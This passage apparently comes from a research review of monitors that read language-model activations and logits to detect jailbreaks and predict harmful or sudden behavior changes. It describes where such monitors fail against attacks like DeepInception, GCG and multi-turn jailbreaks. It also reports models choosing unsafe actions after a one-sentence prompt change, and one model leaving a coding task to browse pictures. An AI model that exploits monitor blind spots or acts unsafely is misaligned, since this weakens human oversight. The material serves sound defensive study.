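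| Readout | First five tokens | Whole answer | Whole answer, Llama | Whole answer, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary margin | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.943 | 0.684 |
| Projection onto the refusal direction | 0.753 | 0.826 | 0.874 | 0.905 |

The projection does better on average, but not in every model. An operator would have to test both on the model in question.

Park and colleagues also use the margin to describe how attacks succeed. They take its value before the answer and its average during the answer, and rescale each one:

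RP = (successful attacks − all harmful prompts) / (harmless prompts in attack format − all harmful prompts)

A value of 0 means that successful attacks look like harmful prompts in general, and 1 means that they look like harmless ones. DeepInception succeeded about equally often against Llama and Qwen, at 55% and 58%, but the value during the answer was 0.84 in Llama and 0.31 in Qwen. Attacks with similar success rates can therefore have different margins. Each value is computed from group averages, so it can't be used to flag a single conversation. The values also shrink as attacks succeed more often, because successful attacks then make up most of the harmful average.

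### Stopping answers early

For a practical test, Park and colleagues stopped any answer in which refusal words had not taken the lead within five tokens, and substituted a standard refusal. Overall, attack success fell from 39.6% to 13.1%:

| Attack | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn | 5.0% → 5.0% | 5.0% → 5.0% | 40.0% → 40.0% | 18.3% → 18.3% |
| GCG | 8.3% → 1.7% | 56.7% → 53.3% | 76.7% → 8.3% | 33.3% → 11.7% |
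| DeepInception | 55.0% → 8.3% | 80.0% → 0.0% | 58.3% → 5.0% | 38.3% → 0.0% |

The rule stopped none of the successful multi-turn attacks in any model. By the rule's definition, refusal words must have led at some point in the first five tokens of all 41 harmful answers.

The false-alarm results support the same conclusion. The rule stopped none of the answers to plain harmless questions, which means that refusal words briefly led in every one of those answers, although there was nothing to refuse. This is probably because words such as "Sure" and "First" usually open a sentence, so their logits drop once the answer is under way. A negative margin at one token is therefore poor evidence of refusal.

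The rule stopped a much larger share of harmless requests when they were written in the attacks' format (46.0%). It stopped about two-thirds of the successful attacks, so much of what it detects seems to be the format. Also requiring the margin before the answer to be below a threshold cut these false alarms to 12.6%, but attack success then fell by only 17.1 percentage points instead of 26.5. With this added requirement, false alarms disappeared in Qwen and Gemma but stayed at 44.4% in Mistral.

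An outside auditor may be unable to compute the margin, because many commercial services reveal only the most likely tokens. In a simulation with Llama, the top 20 tokens at each step included only about 2% to 3% of the refusal list, and the margin computed from them had almost no correlation with the true one. A developer doesn't face this problem because they have all the logits.

### Entropy across intermediate layers

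The logit lens can also show how uncertain a prediction is, whichever words it favors. The usual measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. It ignores which token is which. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, and swapping the two probabilities leaves it at 0.33. So entropy at a single token can't distinguish confident compliance from confident refusal.

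Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, applied the logit lens at eight layers of three models to compare how entropy changes along harmful and harmless prompts. One of their measures is the rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt. Another, monotonicity, is the share of steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction has to come from labeled examples, because entropy tended to fall along harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rise in Gemma.

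| AUROC | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, about 69% of the way through the layers | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Rank correlation, same layer | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Rank correlation, final layer | 0.718 | 0.743 | 0.458 |
| Monotonicity against harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |

On one pair of datasets, average entropy over the prompt did much worse than monotonicity in Llama (0.669 against 0.971) and somewhat worse in the other two models, so the trend contains information that the average loses. Nikolenko and colleagues report that the signal is strongest at intermediate depth, although with the rank correlation, the final layer does much worse only in Gemma.

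The last row of the table is evidence against using the method to detect harm. All three values are below 0.5, so harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones usually scored as more harmful than the harmful prompts did. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure rather than the request it contains. Length may partly explain this result. A model's uncertainty often changes most over the first few tokens of a text, so a short prompt may show a clearer trend whatever its subject. Nikolenko and colleagues leave comparisons with length and topic for future work, and they didn't test whether any prompt produced a harmful answer.

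### What activations add to the output

Logits are available without looking inside the model, so a developer who reads activations needs to know whether they contain information that the logits don't. Thomas Carmichael tested this in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* by trying to predict the model's loss at each token of Wikipedia text. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability.

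Carmichael trained linear probes to predict the loss from middle-layer activations and measured the rank correlation between score and loss. The next step was to remove whatever other quantities could explain. The main one was confidence, the probability of the model's top guess, and another was the activation's length. These are the correlations that remained:

| What the analysis controls for | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Pythia-410M |
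|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Length | 0.514 | 0.646 | 0.212 |
| Confidence | 0.289 | 0.236 | 0.092 |
| Both | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Both, plus the entropy of the output | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and length removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's correlation with loss (range 44% to 76%). Confidence accounts for nearly all of this reduction. Controlling for length alone hardly changes the correlation in GPT-2 or Qwen, so length explains almost none of it. This is better evidence against length as an explanation than the partial correlation of −0.002 reported earlier, which had already controlled for length.

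Some of the remaining correlation could still be recoverable from the final layer. To check, Carmichael trained a small neural network to predict loss from the final layer's activation and controlled for its predictions as well. In GPT-2, this cut the remaining correlation by about half, to 0.140. Making the network up to eight times wider didn't change the result in Qwen2.5-7B. So middle layers seem to contain some information about errors that these final-layer predictors miss, though a better predictor might find more of it.

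The remaining correlation also depends on the choice of controls. Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as too weak to be a usable signal. Qwen2.5-7B exceeds this threshold with the standard controls, but adding output entropy as a control lowers its correlation to 0.103.

### A signal that training can erase

The remaining correlation varies greatly between models. Carmichael measured it in Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data with the same general method. It was between 0.21 and 0.38 in six sizes, but about 0.10 in the 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter versions, which both have 24 layers and 16 attention heads. A second 1.4-billion model, trained on deduplicated data, gave the same result. The 1-billion version, which has 16 layers and 8 heads, reached 0.246 even though its size falls between the two low-scoring versions, so size doesn't explain the difference.

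Saved copies from earlier in training show that the signal was there at first:

| Training step | 256 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 143,000 (end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.315 | 0.303 | 0.134 | 0.252 | 0.257 | 0.246 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.297 | 0.314 | 0.123 | 0.113 | 0.214 | 0.106 |

The larger model ended up predicting text better, so a model can improve at its task while its errors become harder to read from its activations. A developer can't assume that the signal a probe detects in one version of a model will be present in the next.

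The evidence that architecture is responsible is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion versions also share a layer and head count, so if the eight sizes were ranked at random, one of the two matching pairs would take the bottom two places one time in 14. The 1.4-billion model also recovered to 0.214 at step 64,000 before falling again, so its final value may depend partly on when training stopped. Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same activation size but score 0.313 and 0.093, so training must matter as well.

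The practical benefit is modest even where the signal persists. In GPT-2, Carmichael used the probe to flag 20% of tokens and the confidence score to flag 20%, counting any token with above-median loss as an error. Errors that the probe caught and the confidence score missed made up 14.9% of all errors, but random flagging in place of the probe would have given 13.0%. On confidently stated falsehoods in a question-answering test, the probe's AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.57 in three models.

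None of this measures harmful intent. Loss is high on a rare surname in a harmless biography and can be low on fluent instructions for making a weapon. Llama-3.1-8B is among the models that have lost the signal, yet Doda's probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests in a model with the same name. Carmichael proposes running the same test on refusal and deception, and leaves open whether those signals disappear in the same models.

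## Can one readout warn of a sudden change before it happens?

The readouts discussed so far mostly measure a model's present state, but an operator would often prefer one that changes well before the behavior does. Climate scientists and ecologists look for such warnings in systems that tip abruptly from one state to another. Their main warning sign is critical slowing down. They can look for it in a single measured series, but how well this works depends heavily on which series they use.

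### Critical slowing down

A stable system returns to its resting point after a small push. As it approaches some tipping points, the forces pulling it back weaken, so it returns more slowly. The effects of small random pushes then accumulate, and the system wanders further from its resting point, which raises the variance of the readings. Each reading also resembles the previous one more closely, so their autocorrelation rises too.

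Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, use the standard model of such a tipping point:

dX = −(X² + λ) dt + σ dW

X is the system's position, dW is random noise, σ is the noise's strength, and λ is a condition that changes slowly. While λ is negative, the system has a stable resting point at √|λ| and an unstable one at −√|λ|. As λ rises towards zero, the two points approach each other. At zero they merge and vanish in a saddle-node bifurcation, and the system moves to a distant state.

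A small displacement from the stable point shrinks at the rate 2√|λ|. Shrinking by a factor of e takes half a time unit at λ = −1 and five time units at λ = −0.01. The variance of X is approximately σ²/(4√|λ|), so it grows tenfold over the same range.

The method requires the noise to be much faster than the recovery, and the recovery to be much faster than the change in λ. Otherwise there isn't time to estimate a variance before λ changes appreciably.

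### A readout at an angle

An operator rarely knows which direction is losing stability. Suppose the readout Z makes an angle θ with it:

Z = cos θ · X + sin θ · Y

Y stands for everything else in the readout. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assume that Y fluctuates steadily and independently of X, with noise of strength τ and a recovery rate of β. The variance of the readout is then

Var(Z) = cos²θ · σ²/(4√|λ|) + sin²θ · τ²/(2β)

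Only the first term contains λ, so only that term can warn of the tipping point. With σ, τ and β all equal to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Angle θ | Variance at λ = −1 | Variance at λ = −0.01 | Change | Value of λ at which variance is up 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.25 | 2.5 | tenfold | −0.44 |
| 45° | 0.375 | 1.5 | fourfold | −0.16 |
| 80° | 0.492 | 0.560 | +14% | −0.0009 |
| 90° | 0.5 | 0.5 | none | never |

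The rise in autocorrelation also shrinks as the angle increases. Autocorrelation between readings one time unit apart rises from 0.14 to 0.82 at 0°, but only from 0.36 to 0.43 at 80°.

The ratios are the same for any noise strength σ that X and Y share. But σ must be much smaller than 1 for a system to reach λ = −0.01 without first passing the unstable point. With σ = 1, random pushes would carry it past that point long before then.

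In theory, the variance grows without limit at every angle except exactly 90°, so almost every readout eventually gives a warning. The rank test has the same weakness, since any nonzero coupling passes it. At 80°, an operator who waits for a 50% rise in variance is warned only when λ has covered 99.9% of the distance to the tipping point.

Angles this large are normal in activation space. The two harmfulness directions that Llorente-Saguer compared were 73° apart, and at that angle the variance would rise by 40% instead of tenfold. Along a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, it would typically rise by about 0.1%.

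A misaligned readout also makes the tipping point look further away. An operator who assumes that Z is X would infer from the formula that |λ| is proportional to 1/Var(Z)². At 80°, they would conclude from the 14% rise in Var(Z) that 77% of the distance remains, when only 1% does.

Small rises are also hard to detect. If the fluctuations are normally distributed, distinguishing a 14% rise from chance takes roughly 1,000 independent readings early on and another 1,000 later. A fourfold rise takes about ten readings at each stage. A flat readout is therefore not evidence of safety, because the readout may be nearly perpendicular to the change or the record may be too short to reveal a rise.

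Measuring movement instead of position can also weaken the signal. At θ = 0°, the variance of the position grows tenfold, while the variance of the change between readings one time unit apart only doubles. When Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen added inertia to their system, the variance of its velocity didn't rise.

A rising variance also does not prove that a sudden change is near. The formula assumes that Y's fluctuations stay the same size, but a new subject in a conversation could easily make them larger.

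### Watching a few parts of a network

Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, tested how much warning survives when an observer sees only a few parts of a system. They simulated networks of 43 to 217 oscillators that fall into step as the coupling between them increases. The observer watched three to five oscillators and computed one of three statistics: how synchronized they were on average, how much that synchrony varied, or how much each oscillator strayed from its own steady rotation. An automatic detector then looked for an accelerating rise. It detected these shares of the transitions in advance:

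| Oscillators observed | Average synchrony | Variance of synchrony | Variance of individual phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A few, selected by their behavior near the transition | 90% | 1% | 100% |
| A few, selected by their behavior further away | 56% | 2% | 88% |
| The most connected few | 76% | 5% | 91% |
| A random few | 38% | 2% | 82% |
| The least connected few | 9% | 0% | 35% |

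The variance of synchrony is a perfect warning signal when every oscillator is observed, but it is almost useless when only a few are, probably because a few oscillators drift in and out of step by chance, which hides the trend. A statistic that works on a whole system can therefore fail on part of it, even when other statistics computed from the same part succeed.

The best selection method needs data that an operator may not have. Kato and Masuda chose the oscillators by observing the entire network at 90% of the critical coupling. The equivalent for a language model would be a set of conversations recorded shortly before its behavior changed. Kato and Masuda also couldn't measure false alarms, because every simulation was approaching a transition.

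### Do language models slow down before they change?

There is little evidence either way. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) reviewed about 200 papers and made a table showing which dynamical phenomena researchers have found in language models. For text generation, the entry for saddles and the slowing they cause is a question mark, meaning Farid found no study of it. Because the context keeps growing, claims about stability during generation can only be about a projection of the state, such as the most recent tokens.

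The closest thing to a direct test is a student's exploratory experiment with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which used 26 long dialogues. In 14 of them the model was told never to use contractions such as "don't", and the other 12 were jailbreak attempts. The student recorded activations at all 80 layers every five turns, from turn 5 to turn 30. The model violated its instructions in 21 dialogues. The student classified the change as sharp in 20 of these, and it came most often around turn 10.

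At turn 5, activations in the last few layers predicted eventual violation with 71.4% accuracy. That equals 10 correct out of 14, which suggests that the test used only the contraction dialogues. All 12 jailbreak dialogues ended in violation, so there was nothing to predict in them. The model broke the rule in nine of the 14 contraction dialogues, so always predicting a violation would have been 64.3% accurate, only one dialogue worse than using the activations.

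The student also looked for a rise in variance before the violations and found none. But the readings were five turns apart, so when the model breaks the rule around turn 10, there are only one or two earlier readings, too few to estimate a trend in variance. The result neither supports nor rules out critical slowing down. A better test would take a reading at every token in hundreds of dialogues, including many in which the model never breaks the rule.

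Some changes in behavior build up gradually, such as the drift that Lu and colleagues measured along their persona axis. A monitor can track this kind of change using the readout's average, without needing its variance.

### Forecasting from position

A readout's level can also give a warning if the operator knows where the boundary lies. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, propose a formula for when a model's output will turn from desirable to undesirable. They average the next-to-last layer's activations over six desirable phrases to get a vector B, and over six undesirable ones to get D. For the prompt "Is the Earth flat?", these would be phrases like "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat". The readout is

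x = C · (D − B)

where C is the average activation of the conversation so far. A positive x favors undesirable output. For a single prompt A, the number of desirable statements before the first undesirable one is

n* = [A · (B − D)] / [B · (D − B)] × exp[(A·B − B·B)/T]

rounded up, where T is a scaling constant. The top of the fraction measures how firmly the prompt holds the model on the desirable side. The bottom measures how far each desirable statement pushes it towards the other side. If the bottom is negative, desirable statements reinforce themselves, and output that starts out desirable stays that way.

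In the formula, desirable text can push a model towards undesirable text whenever B·D is greater than B·B, which can happen just because D is the longer vector. For example, if B = (1, 0) and D = (1.2, 0.5), then B·D is 1.2 and B·B is 1, so x is positive even for a conversation that is exactly at B. The boundary at x = 0 therefore depends partly on vector length, which was a poor guide to content in earlier experiments.

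The formula does explain how a smooth internal change can produce an abrupt external one. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) gives a toy calculation in which the lead of one kind of output over another goes from 0.021 to 0.001 to −0.012 over three tokens. The output depends only on which kind is ahead, so it stays the same for two tokens and flips on the third. A monitor that reads the lead would detect it shrinking before the output flips, much as the logit margin can separate some successful jailbreaks from failed ones early in an answer.

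Johnson and Huo tested the formula on three prompts in each of six small models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. After the model wrote one token, they used the formula to predict whether undesirable output would come immediately or later. The prediction was right in 16 of 18 cases, an encouraging but small improvement over the 13 that always predicting "immediately" would have gotten right. The method also confuses "The Earth is not flat" with "The Earth is flat", because the two sentences share most of their words.

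In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a 12-billion-parameter model and reported 19 correct predictions out of 21 on the same three prompts. They also analyzed 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The share of earlier content labeled undesirable was the strongest predictor of an undesirable next reply (odds ratio 4.7). An undesirable user message just before the reply was a weaker predictor (odds ratio 2.7), and conversation length had almost no effect.

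This fits the idea that a push in one direction builds up over a conversation. But Johnson and Huo used text labels and didn't measure activations. A conversation about a dangerous subject would also tend to contain undesirable replies both early and late. So the chat data doesn't show that x would have given a warning.

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, point out that these flips occur even when the model always chooses its most likely next token. In that case the prompt fixes the entire answer, so a good enough monitor could in principle predict the flip from the start. Most deployed models choose tokens partly at random, which limits how well any monitor can predict a flip.

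### Sampled tokens and new inputs

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of starting a harmful answer in a certain context. If we run it ten times, about three answers will be harmful. All ten runs have the same activations until the first token that differs. Before that token, a monitor could at most report the 30% chance. It couldn't tell which runs will be harmful, even if it read the full activations instead of one number.

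Li, Karan and Chen (ICML 2025) developed a theory of such moments in *Blink of an eye*. They treat a model's possible outputs as a mixture of groups, such as safe and harmful answers. To find when an output's group is settled, they cut off its ending, have the model write a new one many times, and count how often the result falls into the same group. When they keep only text that both groups have in common, the results can fall into either group, but when they keep a little more, almost all fall into the original's group. They call the stretch of text between these two points a critical window.

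Their theorem makes this precise without assuming any particular form for the text's distribution. The window can be very short. If safe and harmful answers start identically and have almost no overlap k tokens later, the window is k tokens wide, however long the answer is. In many jailbreaks it covers the first few tokens, because safe answers usually open with a refusal. In another of their examples, Claude stopped coding during a demonstration and began to browse pictures of Yellowstone, and the window falls where it first turns to searching for them.

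Li and colleagues cut off answers to reasoning questions at successive points and generated 100 new endings from each. They defined a critical window as a jump of more than 50 percentage points, from one cut to the next, in the chance of reaching the original answer. On a set of mathematics problems, such jumps occurred in 42.2% of answers from Llama-3.1-8B, 30.2% from Phi-3-7B and 16.6% from Qwen-2.5-7B. Llama's answers with a jump were 41 points less accurate than those without one. These results show that sudden commitment is common in ordinary text, though they come from mathematical answers rather than harmful ones.

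A critical window doesn't mean that the model was losing stability beforehand. The chance of each outcome could have been constant until the model drew the deciding token. Farid measured something similar in repetition loops, where a model writes the same words over and over until chance breaks the pattern. The probability of leaving a loop at a given step is roughly

e^(−gap/T)

where the gap is the repeated token's lead in logits over its best competitor, and T is now the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is. In twelve loops from GPT-2, the measured dependence on T matched this formula closely.

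With a gap of 5 and a temperature of 1, the model has about a 0.7% chance of leaving the loop at each step, so it takes about 150 steps to leave on average. If the gap stays constant, this chance is the same one step before the exit as it was 100 steps before. An operator can therefore use the gap to estimate how likely an exit is, but not to predict when it will happen. In Farid's experiments, the gap grew before levelling off, so the loops became more stable over time, which is the opposite of critical slowing down.

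New text from outside can also cause a jump. *History Anchors* (2026) gave models 100 scenarios where the record of earlier steps contained three harmful actions in a row, and asked them to choose the next action. Four leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, never chose an unsafe action. Adding one sentence to the system prompt that asked them to stay consistent with their earlier behavior raised their rate of unsafe choices to between 91% and 98%. For smaller models from the same companies, the rate changed by only 3 to 22 percentage points.

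If such a sentence arrives in the middle of a conversation, a monitor can't predict it from the earlier activations. The monitor can respond only once the model has read the sentence, which still leaves time to stop the answer.

An operator can measure in advance how vulnerable the model is to a sudden change because, unlike a climate scientist, they can copy the system and experiment on the copy. Generating 100 continuations from the current context, as Li and colleagues did, directly estimates the chance of a harmful one, but takes about 100 times the compute of a single answer. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) studies models that repeatedly process their own output, and measures how much outside text is needed to move such a loop from one pattern of behavior to another. If a safety test found that this amount was shrinking over a conversation, that would be a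 sign of weakening stability, even if every passive readout stayed flat.

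## How should a readout be chosen, and when are several needed?

Mathematical guarantees can't certify a readout for a language model, so an operator has to test the candidates on recorded runs. There seems to be no standard way to do this. The procedure below combines checks that researchers have used separately, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Name the target and the time axis (layers, tokens or turns).
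2. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate, and set aside whole families of prompts for a final test.
3. In the remaining runs, look for pairs whose readouts match but whose targets differ.
4. Add the readout's earlier values and measure how much the prediction of the target improves.
5. Add a second readout instead, and compare the improvement.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with controls for output confidence, prompt length and format.
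7. Run the final test once, on the families set aside, at the chosen false-positive rate.

Step 3 applies the idea behind functional observability, that states with different targets must give different readings at some point.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this table are invented. The eight harmful requests use jailbreaks from two families. The target is whether the model is about to comply. P, Q and R are three readouts. Each arrow runs from the reading five tokens ago to the current one.

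| Run | Family | Outcome | P | Q | R now | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Role play | Complies | 1 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 6 | 40 |
| B | Role play | Complies | 3 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 3 | 90 |
| C | Translation | Complies | 2 → 6 | 6 → 7 | 7 | 60 |
| D | Translation | Complies | 5 → 7 | 5 → 6 | 5 | 70 |
| E | Role play | Refuses | 5 → 4 | 3 → 5 | 2 | 50 |
| F | Role play | Refuses | 5 → 5 | 4 → 4 | 4 | 80 |
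| G | Translation | Refuses | 8 → 6 | 6 → 7 | 1 | 45 |
| H | Translation | Refuses | 7 → 7 | 5 → 6 | 3 | 75 |

P and Q look equally bad when judged only by their current readings. Both have an AUROC of 50%, because on each of them every run that complies has the same reading as a run that refuses (A matches E, B matches F, and so on).

P rose from its earlier reading by at least 2 in every run that complied and never rose in the others, so its change separates the two groups with an AUROC of 100%. P was adequate, but the operator was using too short a history of it. Q's earlier readings also match across the two groups, so no score computed from its two readings can have an AUROC above 50%. Adding R raises the AUROC to at least 91%. If longer histories of Q also fail to separate the groups and only adding a new dimension does, Q does not retain the information needed to predict the target.

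Prompt length has an AUROC of 50% here, so it can't explain R's success. If all four complying runs had had longer prompts, R might have been measuring only length. A cutoff of +1 on P's change, chosen from the role-play runs, also works on the translation runs, but eight runs are far too few to set a real threshold.

With real data, both kinds of addition may help a little, or neither may help. An operator can then train a probe on the full activation. If the probe succeeds, the activation contains the information, but along a direction that the readouts miss. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) gives an example from three models that pass activations through the same layers several times. After one pass, the refusal direction computed at full depth separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of 0.880, 0.887 and 0.966. A probe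 trained on the activations after that pass scored 0.960, 0.967 and 0.982.

If the full probe fails too, the labels may be poor, the probe may be too simple, or the model's answer may not be fixed yet.

Step 4 also requires the single number's history. Doda's sequence model and the pooled probes of Chrabąszcz and colleagues add both history and new dimensions, so their success doesn't show which of the two helped.

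### Naming the target

A label such as "refusal" is too vague to serve as a target. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* sorts prompts into four groups by whether the request is harmful and whether the model refuses it. The usual refusal direction runs from harmless requests the model answers to harmful ones it refuses. It had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full data, even when computed from random samples of only 32 prompts per group. But the average cosine fell to about 0.10 when the refused requests were harmless too.

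Both directions could reasonably be called the "refusal direction", yet they are almost perpendicular. The first one's stability shows that the method gives consistent results, but it is no evidence that the direction measures refusal rather than harm. The four groups also provide good pairs for step 3, because an operator can compare runs that match in harmfulness but differ in refusal.

The method used to find a direction also affects what it tracks. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe direction with a difference of means on the same data from Qwen3-1.7B. The difference of means tracked the questions' topics and how current their subject matter was, while the probe direction mostly tracked the style and opening words of a refusal. An operator who wants early warning of compliance may find neither direction suitable.

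A readout should be tested over the same time axis that the monitor will run on. *Don't Ask* (2026) tests whether probes for four states, including wellbeing and impulsivity, still work later in a conversation. It instructs models towards opposite extremes of each state and checks whether the probe scores separate them. From turns 2 to 10, the scores still separated the extremes in the right direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly in 31. Separation shrank for two of the states, from 3.2 to 2.4 standard deviations for interest and from 2.5 to 1.9 for impulsivity. A threshold set on first turns could therefore miss more cases later.

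### Controls

Output confidence is the first thing to control for, because it is available without reading activations and explained most of the error signal that Carmichael's probes detected. An operator can build a baseline from confidence, prompt length and simple text features, and measure what the readout adds. For length and format, pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has about the same number of tokens and the same wrapper is often clearer than a statistical correction.

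*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses 213 matched sets of four prompts to check for effects of format. Each set contains one prompt the model should refuse because it lacks knowledge, one it should refuse for safety, and a control for each. If a shared template made the two kinds of refusal look alike, it should make the controls look alike too. The controls were more similar to each other than the refusals were at every layer. The template therefore can't explain what the refusals have in common beyond what the controls share.

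Comparisons across layers need to control for activation length. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a projection rose from 0.23 at layer 1 to 156.2 at layer 27, mostly because activation length grew. Divided by the average activation length at the same layer, the projection was 0.19 at layer 8 and 0.42 at both layer 16 and layer 24.

A text monitor is a tougher baseline than a few simple features. Gao points out that activations are computed from the text, so an ideal monitor with access to all the same text could always do at least as well as a probe. Real monitors fall short of that ideal, and the size of the probe's advantage depends on the comparison. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also had three language-model judges read the reasoning and predict whether the answer would be harmful. The best judge averaged an AUROC of 82.2%, compared with 96.0% for a pooled probe trained on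 the model's own reasoning. But the probe also had the prompt's activations and labels from the model's own answers, while the judges had only the written reasoning.

### False alarms and held-out families

Operators should set the false-positive rate before comparing readouts, because AUROC can hide the difference that matters. Gao tested monitors for high-stakes prompts using text features, activations or both, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%:

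| Monitor | AUROC | Detected at the 5% threshold | Detected at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text features | 94.0% | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| Activations | 94.5% | 50.0% | 64.6% |
| Both | 95.7% | 64.2% | 74.2% |

Adding the second source of information barely improves AUROC, but at the 5% threshold it lets the monitor catch 26 more high-stakes prompts in every hundred than text features alone. At the 10% threshold, the gain is under 8, and the uncertainty range includes zero. An operator could therefore need both sources at the 5% threshold but only one at the 10% threshold.

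A monitor with a higher AUROC can still perform worse at low false-positive rates. In an exploratory test on predicting refusals, Gao trained a monitor specifically for those rates. Its AUROC fell from 93.4% to 91.8%, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% threshold cut detection from 71.9% to 57.4%, so this kind of training doesn't reliably help.

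A second readout adds another chance of a false alarm. If two readouts each have a 5% false-positive rate and their errors are independent, an alarm that responds to either will go off on 9.75% of harmless cases. Combining them into one score with a single threshold is usually better.

Randomly splitting prompts into training and test sets makes the test too easy, because near-copies of a prompt can end up in both. In the refusal data that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set. Removing them lowered the combined monitor's detection rate at the 5% threshold only from 71.9% to 70.7%, so the overlap had little effect on that result.

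Holding out whole families can make a much bigger difference. Park and colleagues made lists of words that distinguished successful attacks from other answers, then used them to classify finished text. The AUROC was about 0.93 on the same kind of attack and model, but averaged about 0.65 on other kinds. Many of the most useful words named a subject, such as "phishing" or "rootkit", so the lists reflected what each attack was about.

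### Direct comparisons between readouts

No published study seems to compare length, refusal projection, probe score and vocabulary margin as time series on the same runs. Park and colleagues come closest, with the last three. Their comparison of the margin and the projection also included a trained probe and readings at a single token. These are the AUROCs for predicting whether a jailbreak succeeds, averaged over four models:

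| Readout | One token | First five tokens | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary margin | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.744 |
| Refusal projection | 0.725 | 0.753 | 0.826 |
| Trained probe | 0.765 | 0.803 | 0.790 |

The probe does best early, when there is still time to stop an answer, and the projection does best once the answer is complete. The ranking over the whole answer also changes between models. In Llama, the margin is first and the probe is last (0.779). In Mistral, the projection is first and the probe is second (0.842). In Gemma, the three are almost tied. Several of the attacks succeeded only three to five times in 60 attempts, so small differences between the readouts are weak evidence that one is better.

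The Mistral results illustrate steps 4 and 5. The margin's average over the answer scores 0.684. Counting how often the margin changes sign uses more of its history and scores 0.772. Switching to the projection raises the score to 0.905. Using more history therefore closes about 40% of the gap between the margin's average and the projection. Switching to a different direction closes the rest, though a better summary of the margin's history might also close part of that.

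Park and colleagues also tested classifiers that used more of the margin's history, on all 720 attacks together. A classifier given the margin's average over the first five tokens had an AUROC of 0.769, and one given 13 features of the whole curve reached 0.826. But they split the data at random, so every type of attack and every model appeared in training, and some of the gain may come from recognizing the type of attack. The 13 features also cover the end of the answer, when a warning is too late.

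These comparisons don't include activation length. The closest substitute is the length of the logit vector, which Park and colleagues tested on 60 Llama runs with few successful attacks. It scored 0.441, compared with 0.898 for entropy and 0.932 for the margin. This fits the earlier evidence against activation length, but logit length is a different quantity.

### Monitors that keep more dimensions

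Keeping more of the activation doesn't always help much. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares probes on WildGuard, a standard set of harmful and harmless prompts. The linear probe had an F1 score (a combined measure of detection and precision) of 86.9, and a neural-network probe with 257 times as many parameters scored 88.2. When one direction already separates the examples this well, a richer readout has to do better on unfamiliar prompts to be worth using.

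Liu, He and colleagues describe a detector called Sentinel that reads several layers in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They train a small probe on the last prompt token at every layer, then discard weak layers and those whose scores respond similarly to attacks. The detector joins the full activations from the remaining five to eight layers and feeds them to a small classifier. In Llama-3.1-8B, it uses five layers, or 20,480 numbers.

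The best reason to use readouts from several layers is that different attacks hide the signal at different depths. When a prefix described a harmful prompt as fictional, probes on the early layers of Qwen3-4B still detected the prompt, but probes on the last layers largely missed it. A monitor on a late layer would need a second readout from an early layer to catch such prompts.

The comparison with other detectors is less convincing. HiddenDetect, which monitors refusal-related directions, is the closest to a one-number baseline. JBShield looks for safety concepts in individual layers, and GradSafe uses gradients. These are the reported accuracies on two datasets:

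| Dataset | Sentinel | HiddenDetect | JBShield | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 84.3% | 73.9% | 81.7% | 32.2% |
| PIJ | 91.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 66.5% |

The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 84.4% of the examples in Labelled are harmful, so a rule that always answers "harmful" would match Sentinel's accuracy. In Llama-3.1-8B, Sentinel came close to following that rule, flagging about 96% of the harmless examples. With false positives limited to 1%, it detected between 5% and 26% of the harmful examples, depending on the model. The paper describes PIJ as a set of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, so accuracy on it would not measure false positives.

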